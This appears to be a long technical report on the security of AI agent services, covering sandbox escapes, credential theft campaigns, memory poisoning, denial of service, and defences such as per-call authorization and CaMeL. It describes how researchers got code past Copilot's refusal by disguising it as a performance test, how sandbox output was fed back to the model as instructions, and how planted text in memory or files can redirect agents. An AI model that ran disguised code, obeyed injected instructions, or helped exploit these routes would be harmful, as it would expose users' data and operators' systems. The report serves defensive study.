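1. **Process.** Copilot refused to run code that openly inspected its surroundings, but it usually ran the same code when the researchers disguised it as a performance test. The code ran under an account with few privileges.
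2. **Container.** That account could change a startup script that ran as root, which gave the researchers control of the container. They still had no internet access and could not reach other sessions.
3. **Virtual machine.** An internal Azure service on the machine underneath accepted requests from the container without a login. It didn't properly check the names it received, so the researchers could make it write files outside the container. They used this to run commands as root on the virtual machine.

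The attack depended on a service with root privileges that the container should not have been able to contact. It didn't require a flaw in the Linux kernel or the virtual machine monitor.

The researchers looked for other companies' containers on the virtual machine and found none, so they didn't reach other customers. However, the virtual machine had internet access, which gave them a way to send out documents the victim had uploaded to Copilot.

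They could also send text from the sandbox back to Copilot as a program's output. The researchers' original prompt told Copilot to treat that output as instructions, so an attacker could use Copilot's access to the victim's email and files, most of which never entered the sandbox. A service that isolates generated code still has to treat the code's output as untrusted text.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in the startup script in March 2026 and the route to the virtual machine, CVE-2026-32193, in mid-April. The researchers recorded their final demonstration after the fix and had to simulate its internet connection.

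### Reaching other customers

Separate containers can still share storage. *SandboxEval* (2025) describes an earlier study of OpenAI's sandbox in which one session could read files from another. A session can do this without escaping its container, because the container itself makes those files available.

Services that support the sandboxes can also connect them. In September 2026, Check Point reported that ChatGPT containers belonging to different accounts could exchange information through a shared internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how an attacker could use this channel to send instructions to a victim's agent and steal data. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, the service was a copy of Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages, and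 OpenAI has since shut it down.

A sandbox without internet access often needs an internal source of software libraries, so other platforms may have similar connections. The shared service itself has to keep customers from leaving messages for one another, including through details such as file names, because giving each customer a microVM doesn't prevent this.

### The data-analysis service with two sandboxes

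Suppose the company first puts its Python tool in one long-running container that serves every customer. The container runs in privileged mode, inherits the web server's environment variables and can open the shared uploads folder. The virtual machine it runs on has a cloud role with broad permissions.

In a better design, the company starts a new microVM for each session and deletes it afterwards. It copies in only the current customer's spreadsheet and gives the microVM no passwords, keys or cloud role. It also blocks all network connections, including DNS lookups, and limits processor time and memory.

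| What the attacker wants | Badly configured sandbox | Well-configured sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet in the current session | Can read it | Can read it |
| Other customers' uploads | Can read them in the shared folder | Finds no copies |
| Model API key and database password | Can print the environment variables | Finds no copies |
| The company's cloud account | Can request the role's credentials | Has no role to use |
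| Internal services and the internet | Can contact them | Cannot connect |
| The machine underneath | Can exploit the privileged mode or a kernel flaw | Needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or another way across the boundary |

An account holder who attacks a well-configured sandbox gains little more than limited processor time. The author of a malicious spreadsheet may gain more, because when an honest customer uploads it, the resulting program runs in the same sandbox as that customer's data, which may include other spreadsheets from the session.

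The program can't send that data out itself, but it can include the data in its output, which goes to the model. The web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox and has internet access. If the output leads the model to fetch an address that contains the data, the request sends the data out. The database tool also runs outside the sandbox and still connects with the company's password. Isolating the Python tool therefore protects the host from generated code but doesn't restrict what the model can do with the other two tools.

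The company also has to move charts and other results out of the microVM. To avoid repeating Semantic Kernel's mistake, the host's code, not the model or the generated program, should choose the path where each file is saved. The host should store the files as data and never run them.

The company can test much of this by running a few harmless programs inside the Python tool. The programs can list the environment variables, try to contact the metadata service, look up a domain name that the company controls, and search for a marker file left by another test account. The company should repeat the tests after each update and on a regular schedule, because a provider may change a sandbox's behaviour even when the company's own code hasn't changed.

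## What attackers take from a compromised host

Attackers usually run code on a host to gain something else, and what they can gain depends on what the server process's privileges give access to. Much of this is the same on an agent service as on any web server. But an agent service almost always also holds a key for a model provider, and it may store text that the model will read in later conversations.

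| Goal | Where it lies on the host | What the attacker gains | Do ordinary web servers hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Environment variables and settings files | Models, machines and data at the owner's expense, or something to sell | Yes, sometimes including AI keys |
| Users' conversations and files | Upload folders, chat histories, logs, databases | Material for fraud or extortion, and any passwords that users pasted in | Files and records, but seldom long conversations |
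| Source code and system prompts | The application's folder | A copy of the product and a map of its flaws | Source code, but no system prompt |
| Control of other users' answers | The application's code | A way to deceive users or capture what they type | Yes, in the form of altered pages |
| Lasting access | Login keys, startup settings, agent memory | A way back in after a repair | Yes, apart from agent memory |
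| Computing power | Processor, memory, network connection | Cryptocurrency, or a base for other attacks | Yes |
| Disruption | Disk, memory, the company's model bill | Harm to the company, perhaps a ransom | Yes, though few have a model bill |

### Credentials and stolen model access

A stolen API key still works after the attacker has left the host and the company has repaired the flaw. According to Liu, Deng and colleagues, most applications keep their OpenAI key in the host's environment variables, where an intruder can read it with one short command. Other secrets may be in a .env file, a text file of settings that the application loads at startup.

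Security companies use the term LLMjacking for the theft of model access, in which an attacker uses a stolen key to run models at the owner's expense. A general cloud key may work as well as a model provider's key, because cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to models, in Amazon's case through a service called Bedrock. In November 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intrusion in which the attacker found AWS credentials in public storage, gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and ran Bedrock models on the victim's account.

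Much of this work is automated. For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers posted working AWS keys on public sites. Bots found the keys, checked each key's permissions and tried to run AI models with them.

Thieves can also sell model access, but there is better evidence that they use it themselves. The attackers in a large campaign in November 2026 ranked stolen credentials by their estimated black-market value, which is the clearest hint of a market.

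### React2Keys

The security company CloudSEK discovered that campaign and named it React2Keys. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that it ran from November 9 to 19. The victims were general web servers, not agent services in particular. They ran vulnerable versions of React Server Components, software for building web pages. The flaw, called React2Shell, lets outsiders run code without logging in.

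| Type of credential | Number stolen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application secrets, such as tokens specific to one program | 20,636 | 38.1% |
| Authentication, such as session secrets | 9,581 | 17.7% |
| Databases | 7,778 | 14.4% |
| Cloud services | 7,777 | 14.4% |
| Communication services, such as Slack | 3,100 | 5.7% |
| AI services, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | 2,989 | 5.5% |
| Payment services, such as Stripe | 2,091 | 3.9% |
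| Software development services, such as GitHub | 166 | 0.3% |
| Total | 54,118 | 100% |

Fewer than one server in six had an AI credential, even assuming each credential came from a different server. An agent service that rents its model always has one, so it is a more valuable target than the average web server. These figures come from the attackers' own log of what they took and don't show how many credentials still worked.

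Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* describes how attackers tested stolen API keys by sending requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out which keys worked and what limits applied. They kept working keys that had run out of credit, in case the owners added more. So although a spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key, the company still has to replace the key.

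The attackers ran part of the campaign at their victims' expense. They used stolen access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and set up more servers on stolen cloud accounts to look for new victims. Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) adds that the attackers checked six public records of new website certificates every three minutes, so a new site could become a target within minutes of going online.

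Earlier campaigns used the same flaw. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) mentions attempts to collect OpenAI keys along with cloud credentials. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* counts at least 766 compromised hosts in another campaign, whose tools harvested login keys and other credentials. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a third, with more than 900 confirmed break-ins.

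In the Bissa campaign, keys for AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*. In React2Keys, they ranked sixth of eight categories. The rankings may differ because the investigators sorted the credentials differently or because the victims were different kinds of business. In both campaigns, the attackers collected whatever the servers held, so an agent service can lose its model key without being specifically targeted.

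### The Langflow campaigns

Other attackers did target agent software. Langflow, the program for building agents mentioned earlier, is attractive because its users typically give it keys for model providers, AWS and databases. Developers can publish an agent as a "flow", a diagram of steps that visitors can run without logging in. The flaw CVE-2026-33017 let visitors send their own flow containing Python code, which the server then ran.

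Langflow's developers published an advisory on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC, and Sysdig put decoy servers online within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records what happened next:

1. After 20 hours, four network addresses sent the same test. It ran a harmless command that identifies the current user account and reported the result to an outside server.
2. Between 21 and 24 hours, attackers with their own scripts listed folders, read the host's list of user accounts and tried to download another program.
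3. After about 25 hours, an attacker copied the environment variables, then searched the application's folder for databases and .env files and read the .env files.

No ready-made attack code was public at the time, so Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory. They took 20 hours to reach these decoys but may have reached real servers sooner. Sysdig saw six addresses in 48 hours and suspects that one operator used the first four and another used the other two.

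Attackers were much slower to exploit a second flaw, CVE-2026-0768. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, published it on January 23 and notes that an attacker's code runs as root. Exploitation began in late August, about seven months later. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports more than 360 attempts on decoys run by the security company VulnCheck. The attackers again looked for environment variables and secret keys, and also for access through SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely.

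Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited. It has since added 11 more. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* also counts more than 15,000 successful attempts on decoys using three other Langflow flaws. This shows that an exposed Langflow server will attract attacks, but it is weak evidence of how many companies were affected, because the targets were decoys and one attacker can make thousands of attempts.

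### KeyHunter: from one host into a cloud account

Attackers are harder to observe after the theft because they move elsewhere. *NATS-as-C2*, by Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, follows one intruder through all of May 5, 2026 (UTC). The intruder called the tools KeyHunter.

| Time | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 04:13 | Began probing a program that serves AI models |
| 09:12 | Ran code on a Langflow server through CVE-2026-33017 and copied its environment variables, including an AWS key |
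| 09:21 | Used the key for the first time, and AWS accepted it |
| 09:21 to 13:39 | Listed the account's storage, machines, costs and permissions, and tried to run models on Bedrock |
| 14:03 | Returned to the Langflow server to install a program of their own |

The key was first used nine minutes after it was stolen. The intruder didn't need to escape Langflow's container first, and tried to do so only later, using known attacks on the Linux kernel.

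The intruder tried to install a worker program that would take orders from a central server. It could search for the keys that developers sometimes leave in snippets posted on code-sharing websites, and could check whether AWS and AI keys still worked. Clark sees cloud keys and AI keys as separate sources of income from the same theft. The installation failed because one version lacked permission to report back to the central server and the other crashed when it couldn't get enough memory.

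Clark doesn't say whether the Langflow server belonged to a real company or was a decoy, or whether any Bedrock request succeeded. The case is good evidence of what this intruder wanted and how quickly they moved, but not of what a victim would have lost.

### Conversations, files and source code

Agents keep more of their users' data than a developer may expect. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues examined 148 places in the code of five well-known agents that retain data after the agent has answered. Of the places that keep data until the chat session ends, 27.4% store the conversation, including tool results. Of those that never delete data, 37.9% belong to tools that download files, and most of the rest write logs for developers. An intruder may therefore find customers' data outside the folder meant for uploads.

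An agent host holds customers' files, as an ordinary web server can, but it also holds conversations that reveal what customers wanted to know about those files and why. This could help an intruder plan fraud or extortion. Some customers also paste passwords into their questions, which gives the intruder further access.

The React2Keys attackers used stolen credentials to get into corporate databases, and the Langflow intruders searched for database files. Neither group is known to have taken agent users' conversations in particular. Ruflo's flaw would have exposed such conversations, but it was a research finding.

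Intruders can also read the company's unpublished source code, which may be worth copying and shows where the application's other flaws are. The system prompt is a weaker reason to break in, because an attacker can sometimes get it just by questioning the model, but it would make a copy of the service built for rehearsing attacks more accurate.

React2Keys also extended to private code repositories. Credentials for software development services were the smallest group stolen, but one of them may let a thief change a program that other companies install, which would spread the damage well beyond the first victim.

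### Control of the answers other users see

A prompt that misleads a model normally affects only the attacker's own conversation, unless the agent stores it, but an intruder who can change the application's code can affect every user's conversations. After their attacks on live services, Liu, Deng and colleagues tested this on copies of vulnerable applications that they installed themselves, to avoid disturbing the public versions.

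In the first experiment, researchers changed the main program file of an application that answers questions about data tables. A user who asked for details of a file received "I don't know!" instead of the answer. An attacker could also insert false information or a link to a fraudulent site.

The second experiment used an application that asks each user for their own model key. The researchers added code that recorded the key and sent it to the attacker. The application otherwise worked as before, so the user saw no sign of the theft. The paper also describes a phishing attack in which the altered page does not work until the user downloads a "secret token" that is malware.

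These attacks work only if the server process has permission to change its own program files. A company can remove that permission, and regularly restarting the service from a clean copy erases the changes. Still, the experiments show that a break-in can harm users who never saw the attacker's text, even if the attacker finds nothing valuable on the host.

Attackers can alter an ordinary website in the same way, for example by adding a false login form. Tampering may be harder to notice in an agent service because its answers vary anyway. If the data-analysis service gave a customer the wrong average order value for March, she would probably blame the model. The service doesn't ask customers for model keys, but an intruder could use the second technique to capture their passwords and spreadsheets.

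### Lasting access and altered memory

An intruder can keep access to a host after the company repairs the flaw. According to Clubic, the React2Keys attackers added their own SSH key to servers so they could log in normally afterwards. KeyHunter's installation script would have set up its worker as a system service that restarted after every crash or reboot. Intruders use the same methods on ordinary web servers, and investigators know where to look for them.

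A less familiar target is agent memory, the notes that an agent loads into later conversations. An intruder with access to these notes can add an instruction, such as a rule to send a copy of every report to an outside address. The instruction is ordinary text and may be stored in a database on another machine, so it can survive a complete rebuild of the host.

Planting text this way should work more often than persuading an agent to store it, because an intruder on the host can skip the storage stage of the attack that Xie and colleagues tested. If later sessions loaded the text and acted on it at the rates measured in that study, the attack would succeed about 56% of the time instead of 42%. This is a rough estimate, because Xie and colleagues never altered the memory directly.

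No published account of the Langflow or React2Keys campaigns mentions altered agent memory. Intruders may not have thought of it, or may see no need for it while SSH keys give them access. Investigators could also miss it, since a note planted in memory looks like any other note. After a break-in, a company should therefore restore its agents' memory from a copy made before the intruder arrived, or delete the memory.

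### Computing power

Cryptomining needs no buyer and no valuable data, so almost any host is worth attacking. SC Media's *Critical Langflow vulnerability exploited to deploy Monero cryptocurrency miner* places one such campaign, which also used CVE-2026-33017, between March 27 and April 15, 2026. Trend Micro, the security company that discovered it, reports that the malware turned off the host's security controls and set itself up to keep running. It could also spread to other machines that accepted the same SSH keys.

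The attackers used an existing miner that would also have run on an ordinary web server, and added only a new way to break in. Cybersecurity Help's *Critical Langflow bug exploited to deploy Flodrix botnet malware* describes how attackers used an older Langflow flaw in 2025 to install botnet malware rather than a miner. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together.

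Mining slows the victim's service and raises its bill, which is usually less serious than losing customers' data. But a company that finds a miner should assume the intruder could also read everything the server process could, and should replace its keys.

### Disruption

Attackers who control a host can erase its data, as The Hacker News notes in its report on CVE-2026-33017. Attackers can also stop an agent service without breaking in, by overloading it. Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, a tool that tests for flaws that allow this, and they assume the attacker is a remote user who can only send prompts.

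AgentDoS finds operations that store data and works out when the agent releases the space, because this determines how to attack:

- If the agent releases the space after each answer, the attacker has to exhaust it with a single prompt. One popular agent would load the same large web page into memory as many times as the user asked, so a request to load it 1,000 times could use up the memory.
- If the agent releases the space when the chat session ends, the attacker keeps the session open. Another agent saved the result of every database query in memory until then, so a user could repeatedly ask for a whole table.
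- If the agent never releases the space, the attacker can return as often as necessary. A third agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 MB, and limited the number of messages in a session. It never deleted the files, though, and anyone could start a new session.

By that estimate, about 34 downloads, run one after another, would fill an empty 10 GB disk in 17 minutes. The server therefore has to limit each user's total storage and check how much space is left, as well as limiting each request.

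AgentDoS found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 had received CVE numbers by publication. It counted a flaw only if the agent stopped responding, and the researchers confirmed all 36 by hand. They gave each agent the minimum hardware its developers recommended, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if they recommended none. A larger host would take longer to overload, but undeleted files would eventually fill its disk too.

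The researchers also examined 103 of the places AgentDoS had not flagged and found two real flaws. At that rate, the roughly 2,000 unflagged places would contain nearly 40, although two cases are a weak basis for an estimate. One of the two flaws was in the agent SuperAGI, which deleted each session's downloads, but an attacker could use path traversal to save a file outside the folder it emptied.

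Luo and colleagues say that flooding a rented model with work is unlikely to stop the service for other users, because large providers keep their customers' workloads apart. The company renting the model may still have to pay for the work. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that drive up an agent's resource use through long chains of tool calls. An ordinary website can also be overloaded, but a short message to it seldom triggers a series of paid operations.

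All of this evidence comes from laboratories. It shows that many agents lack basic limits, but not that attackers are exploiting this. Disruption makes money for an attacker only if someone pays them to do it or the victim pays to make it stop.

### Ranking the goals for the data-analysis service

The company has to weigh how likely each attack is against how much harm it would do. This ranking assumes the simplest version of the service, in which the Python tool runs directly on the host. Most of the evidence from incidents is about ordinary web servers.

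| Rank | Goal | Reason for the rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database password and any cloud credentials | They open every account and saved result, or other machines | Incidents |
| 2 | Customers' spreadsheets and conversations | The customers suffer the harm, and the company can't undo it | Incidents for connected databases, but not for agent conversations |
| 3 | Model API key | Theft is likely, but a spending limit caps the loss | Incidents |
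| 4 | Lasting access | It lets an intruder return for everything else | Incidents for SSH keys, none found for altered memory |
| 5 | Control of answers | It could harm every customer but takes more effort | Laboratory only |
| 6 | Computing power | Mining is common, but the harm is mostly a higher bill | Incidents |
| 7 | Disruption | Any account holder can try it, but the company can usually recover | Laboratory only |
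| 8 | Source code and system prompt | They help with later attacks but do little direct harm | Incidents for source code |

Other services would need a different order. Control of answers might come first for a service that gives medical advice, and the model key would probably come first for one that keeps no customer data.

The well-configured sandbox described earlier would change the ranking for the data-analysis service too. Disruption would move up, because the web-fetching tool would still save downloads on the host and every question would still add to the model bill. The database password would stay at the top, because the database tool runs outside the sandbox.

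## Checks between the model and the server's functions

The data-analysis service's database tool doesn't run in a sandbox, so the company has to limit what the model can do with it. The company can inspect each tool call before the tool runs, when the call is just a function name and some values that ordinary code can compare with a rule.

Capability gating determines whether the agent has a database tool at all, while per-call authorization determines whether a specific call is allowed, such as whether customer 5 may open saved result 812. Checking the call's format isn't enough to authorize it, because that confirms only that 812 is a whole number, not whose result it is.

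### What frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read the source code of the agent frameworks LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe. He looked for code that checks the values the model passes to a function against a policy before the function runs, and refuses the call if they don't match. All three let developers limit which tools the model can call, but none authorizes individual calls by default.

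LangChain finds the tool that the model named, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values don't block it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit restricts calls through a list of permitted actions and the permissions of the developer's API key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

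To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's ordinary code a fixed tool call that redirected a shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain ran it against a mock payment system, and a similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because he wrote the call himself, the test shows what the frameworks do once a model has been misled, but doesn't measure how often models are misled. He doesn't call the gap a vulnerability, since the frameworks leave authorization to the developer, who can add it. The software on Stripe's servers may make further checks, but he didn't examine it.

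Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it, and about the frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen by reading their code. They found that the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules offer partial protection. An access token works only for the server it was issued for, but an agent has no standard way to give another agent a narrower version of its own authority. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of protection, though Mellafe Zuvic's separate finding on LangGraph supports theirs.

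### ScopeGate's decision procedure

Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a check that runs between the model and the tools and contains no language model. In his demonstration, a shop's agent has a tool that changes which account receives the shop's money. The shop's policy lists one verified account, acct_MERCHANT_001. The table shows two calls to this tool, assuming that the policy also requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request.

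| Stage | Test | Call naming acct_MERCHANT_001 | Call naming acct_ATTACKER_999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Authorization | Is each restricted value on its list of permitted values? | Yes | No |
| Money | If the tool moves money, is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling? | Does not apply | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Has the application supplied the key? | Yes | Not reached |
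| Decision | | Allow | Refuse |

ScopeGate refuses a call if it fails any stage or if the check itself produces an error. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the attacker's call through ScopeGate, the tool never ran.

An early version of the money stage had a serious flaw. It tested whether the amount was too large, but the special value NaN ("not a number") passed because a computer never evaluates NaN as greater than anything. The current version checks that the amount is a finite number within the permitted range, so it rejects NaN.

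If an injected instruction made the agent issue a refund that nobody requested, ScopeGate would still allow it as long as the account was verified and the amount was below the ceiling. The published procedure keeps no running total, so several refunds just under the ceiling could all pass. It also looks up permitted values by tool, not by user, so a service with many customers would have to load a separate policy for each session.

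### How much the tests prove

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 predefined ways to bypass ScopeGate, including account names with invisible characters or look-alike letters, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate blocked all of them. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls in the 40-round test described earlier, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These samples are small. Even if the 48 attempts had been a random sample of all possible bypasses, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence). For the 29 adaptive attempts, the limit is about 10%. ScopeGate could be refusing as many as 26% of legitimate calls and still have allowed all ten in the test. The attempts weren't a random sample, because the same person wrote the check and the fixed tests, and a single model, GLM-5.2, made the adaptive attempts.

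The better evidence is the procedure itself, which is about 20 lines long and gives the same answer every time. An engineer can read it and see that an account missing from the list can't pass. Reading it doesn't show that the list is right or that every tool call goes through the check.

### Where the policy comes from

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. Suppose the shop had a second agent that read suppliers' emails and added their bank details to the list of verified accounts. An attacker could send that agent a false invoice, and ScopeGate, though working correctly, would then approve payments to the attacker because the attacker's account would be on the list.

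But a fixed list also blocks legitimate requests, such as a customer's first payment to a new landlord. *AgentCap* (2026) handles this by also checking where a value came from. The policy's author marks the user's instruction as trusted and retrieved text as untrusted, so the agent can pay a recipient the user named but not one that appeared only in a document. The approval covers a limited number of calls, which addresses repeated refunds.

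Other designs let a model write the rules for each task. In *ToolFence* (2026), a separate model reads only the user's request and the tool definitions, then produces limits on the calls the agent may make. This prevents a planted web page from influencing that model, but an attacker with an account can still influence it through the request they write.

Rules written for each task can also be too strict. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Progent, a system that restricts tool calls and updates its restrictions as the agent works. When there were no attacks, two models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of a set of open-ended tasks without a defence, but less than 7% with Progent. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced those tasks, attributes Progent's losses to the difficulty of assigning the right permissions when an agent has many tools.

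A reasonable compromise is to let a model narrow the company's policy but never widen it. A corrupted rule could then make the agent less useful but could not give the attacker new permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi apply the same principle to agents that delegate work to one another by letting each agent pass on only part of its own authority. With this limit, a compromised agent in 2,000 simulated cases could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one unrestricted credential.

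Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a model takes to answer. The main burden of per-call authorization is deciding what to permit.

### Validating arguments inside the tool

A tool can also reject dangerous values itself, just before they reach the sink. The check has to suit the operation, but it protects the tool no matter which model or framework calls it, and even if a network attacker calls it directly.

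Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build web addresses rather than the model. In their concert-ticket site, the model would supply only an event's identifier, and the server would turn it into an address on an approved site. For database queries that a model writes, they recommend a read-only login, a list of permitted tables and a check of the query's structure. For customer records, they recommend that the tool search only those the current user may see.

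A tool that has to accept arbitrary addresses is harder to protect. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to a simpler text format. Markdownify originally checked only that the address wasn't empty. Its maintainer then limited it to ordinary web addresses and blocked private network ones, but a user pointed out that the filter could still be bypassed.

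Such filters often check only the hostname in a URL, which an attacker can point at an internal machine, as in DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the server has to look up the name, check the resulting IP address, connect to exactly that address, and repeat these steps for every redirect.

Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, 43 of them taint-style. The repairs they examined changed an average of 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files and took maintainers an average of 37.3 days. Four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

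### Separating untrusted text from decisions

Validation inside a tool can't tell whether the user wanted the call at all. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this by deciding which calls to make before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting, when Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel:

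1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the channel's messages where the planning model can't read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts an address from the messages.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before it sends the message, a policy function examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

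A stranger's posted instruction to delete the channel has no effect because the program contains no step that deletes it. However, a stranger who posts a false address for Bob may change where the message goes, and only the policy in step 4 can prevent that.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this difference. Planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time even against an undefended agent, whereas attacks that corrupted the data succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL's normal mode reduced the success rate of the data attacks to 23.1%, and its strict mode reduced it to zero.

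Strict mode also tracks which choices in the program depended on untrusted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis, confirms that labelling only the data isn't enough for every plan. It also finds that an attacker who can see the arguments of a refused call may learn private data from them, but in the analysed case, showing only the refused tool's name was harmless.

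An attacker can also influence which of the program's prepared branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent's ordinary step for dismissing such notices took it to the attacker's website.

Planning ahead makes agents less capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer tasks, the leading models kept at most 57% of their performance. On *AgentDyn*'s open-ended tasks, where agents can't plan every step in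 advance, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agents completed no tasks.

In a separate security test, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, and attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without CaMeL. All the remaining successes happened when one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions for another, whose planning model then treated the text as a user's request. The researchers stopped these attacks by having agents send untrusted text separately from the instructions.

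Later designs also check the plan before running it. Nikolaou and colleagues' system can reject a plan that would disconnect a machine from a network without the required approval. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, plans with generic tools and then matches these to the installed ones, so that a malicious tool's description can't influence the plan. In 1,054 test cases, no planted instruction got an attacker's tool to run, and the agent used the right tool in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, average costs ranged from $0.01 to $0.55 per request and average times from 11 to 48 seconds.

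CaMeL's threat model assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. In the data-analysis service, it could therefore protect an honest customer from a stranger's web page, but not the server from an attacker with an account, who would be writing to the planning model directly. Spreadsheets are also an awkward fit for the design, because the model normally needs the column names before it can write a program, and a stranger's spreadsheet could have an instruction in a column name.

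### Security warnings in tool descriptions

The approach that takes the least work changes only the text that describes a tool to the model. Shi and colleagues found that 7% of 1,856 MCP tools had descriptions with explicit security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, adds a warning to the description that covers what the tool can do, which arguments an attacker might control and which requests to refuse. It can also prompt the model to reconsider each call before making it.

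The test used GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts aimed at known types of flaws in MCP servers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool's description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

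Most of the benefit came from asking the model to reconsider, which required an extra step. A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as a warning about the right one, and much better than a general warning. This suggests that a detailed warning mostly makes the model more cautious, whether or not it is accurate.

The warnings could make the model too cautious and lead it to refuse ordinary requests. The benchmark contained only malicious prompts, so a model that refused every request would have scored zero, the best possible result. A company would need to test how many ordinary requests the warnings block before it could judge whether they are worth using.

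The researchers present SpellSmith as comparable to repairing the code and much cheaper, but the two figures measure different things. About 90% of the repairs worked, and those stopped the known attack whatever prompt the attacker used. A warning has to work on every attempt, and it does nothing against someone who calls the tool without a model. In TicketOracle, a planted review got Llama 3.3 to break a rule that existed only in the model's instructions, though the other six models did not break it. Warnings are useful while a company waits for a repair or when it can't change the tool's code, but they don't replace authorization.

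### When the argument is a program

These checks work best on arguments with a narrow meaning, such as an account number, which a check can compare with a list. The Python tool's argument is a whole program, and no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will open a particular file. Lists of forbidden words don't solve this, as the bypasses of PandasAI and Semantic Kernel showed.

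Separating planning from untrusted text doesn't solve the problem either. The agents in *INFUSE* have a single tool, which runs any Unix shell command. A plan or rule that permits this tool permits nearly everything the agent can do, unless it also restricts the commands.

The company can check the conditions under which a program runs, such as who requested it, which files it receives and how long it may take. The sandbox determines what the program can do after it starts.

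### One check for each tool of the data-analysis service

| Tool | Check before the tool runs | A call it refuses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The result's owner must match the customer number in the login session | Customer 5 asks for customer 9's saved result | An instruction hidden in customer 5's own results |
| Web fetching | The numerical address must be outside the company's network, including after a redirect | A request for an internal administrative page | A request that carries a customer's data to an outside site |
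| Python | The spreadsheet must belong to the logged-in customer | A program that needs another customer's upload | Anything the program does inside the sandbox |

The database check is easiest to enforce if the model no longer writes SQL. Customers only need to list and open their saved results, so the developer can write those queries in advance and let the model supply only a result number. The server adds the customer number itself, because if the model could supply it, an attacker would only have to claim to be someone else, as in Pedro and colleagues' job-listing site.

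The web-fetching tool needs a second rule to stop data from leaving. The server could fetch only addresses that the customer typed, as *AgentCap*'s approach suggests. An instruction hidden in a spreadsheet could then not make the agent contact an attacker's site. The agent also could not follow links on the pages it reads, so the company might ask the customer to approve each new address.

These checks protect the database and the network only if no program can bypass them. In the simplest version of the service, the Python tool runs on the host, where a customer's program could read the database password and connect to the database directly, without triggering the database tool's check. The company therefore has to isolate the Python tool before it can rely on the checks for the other two tools.
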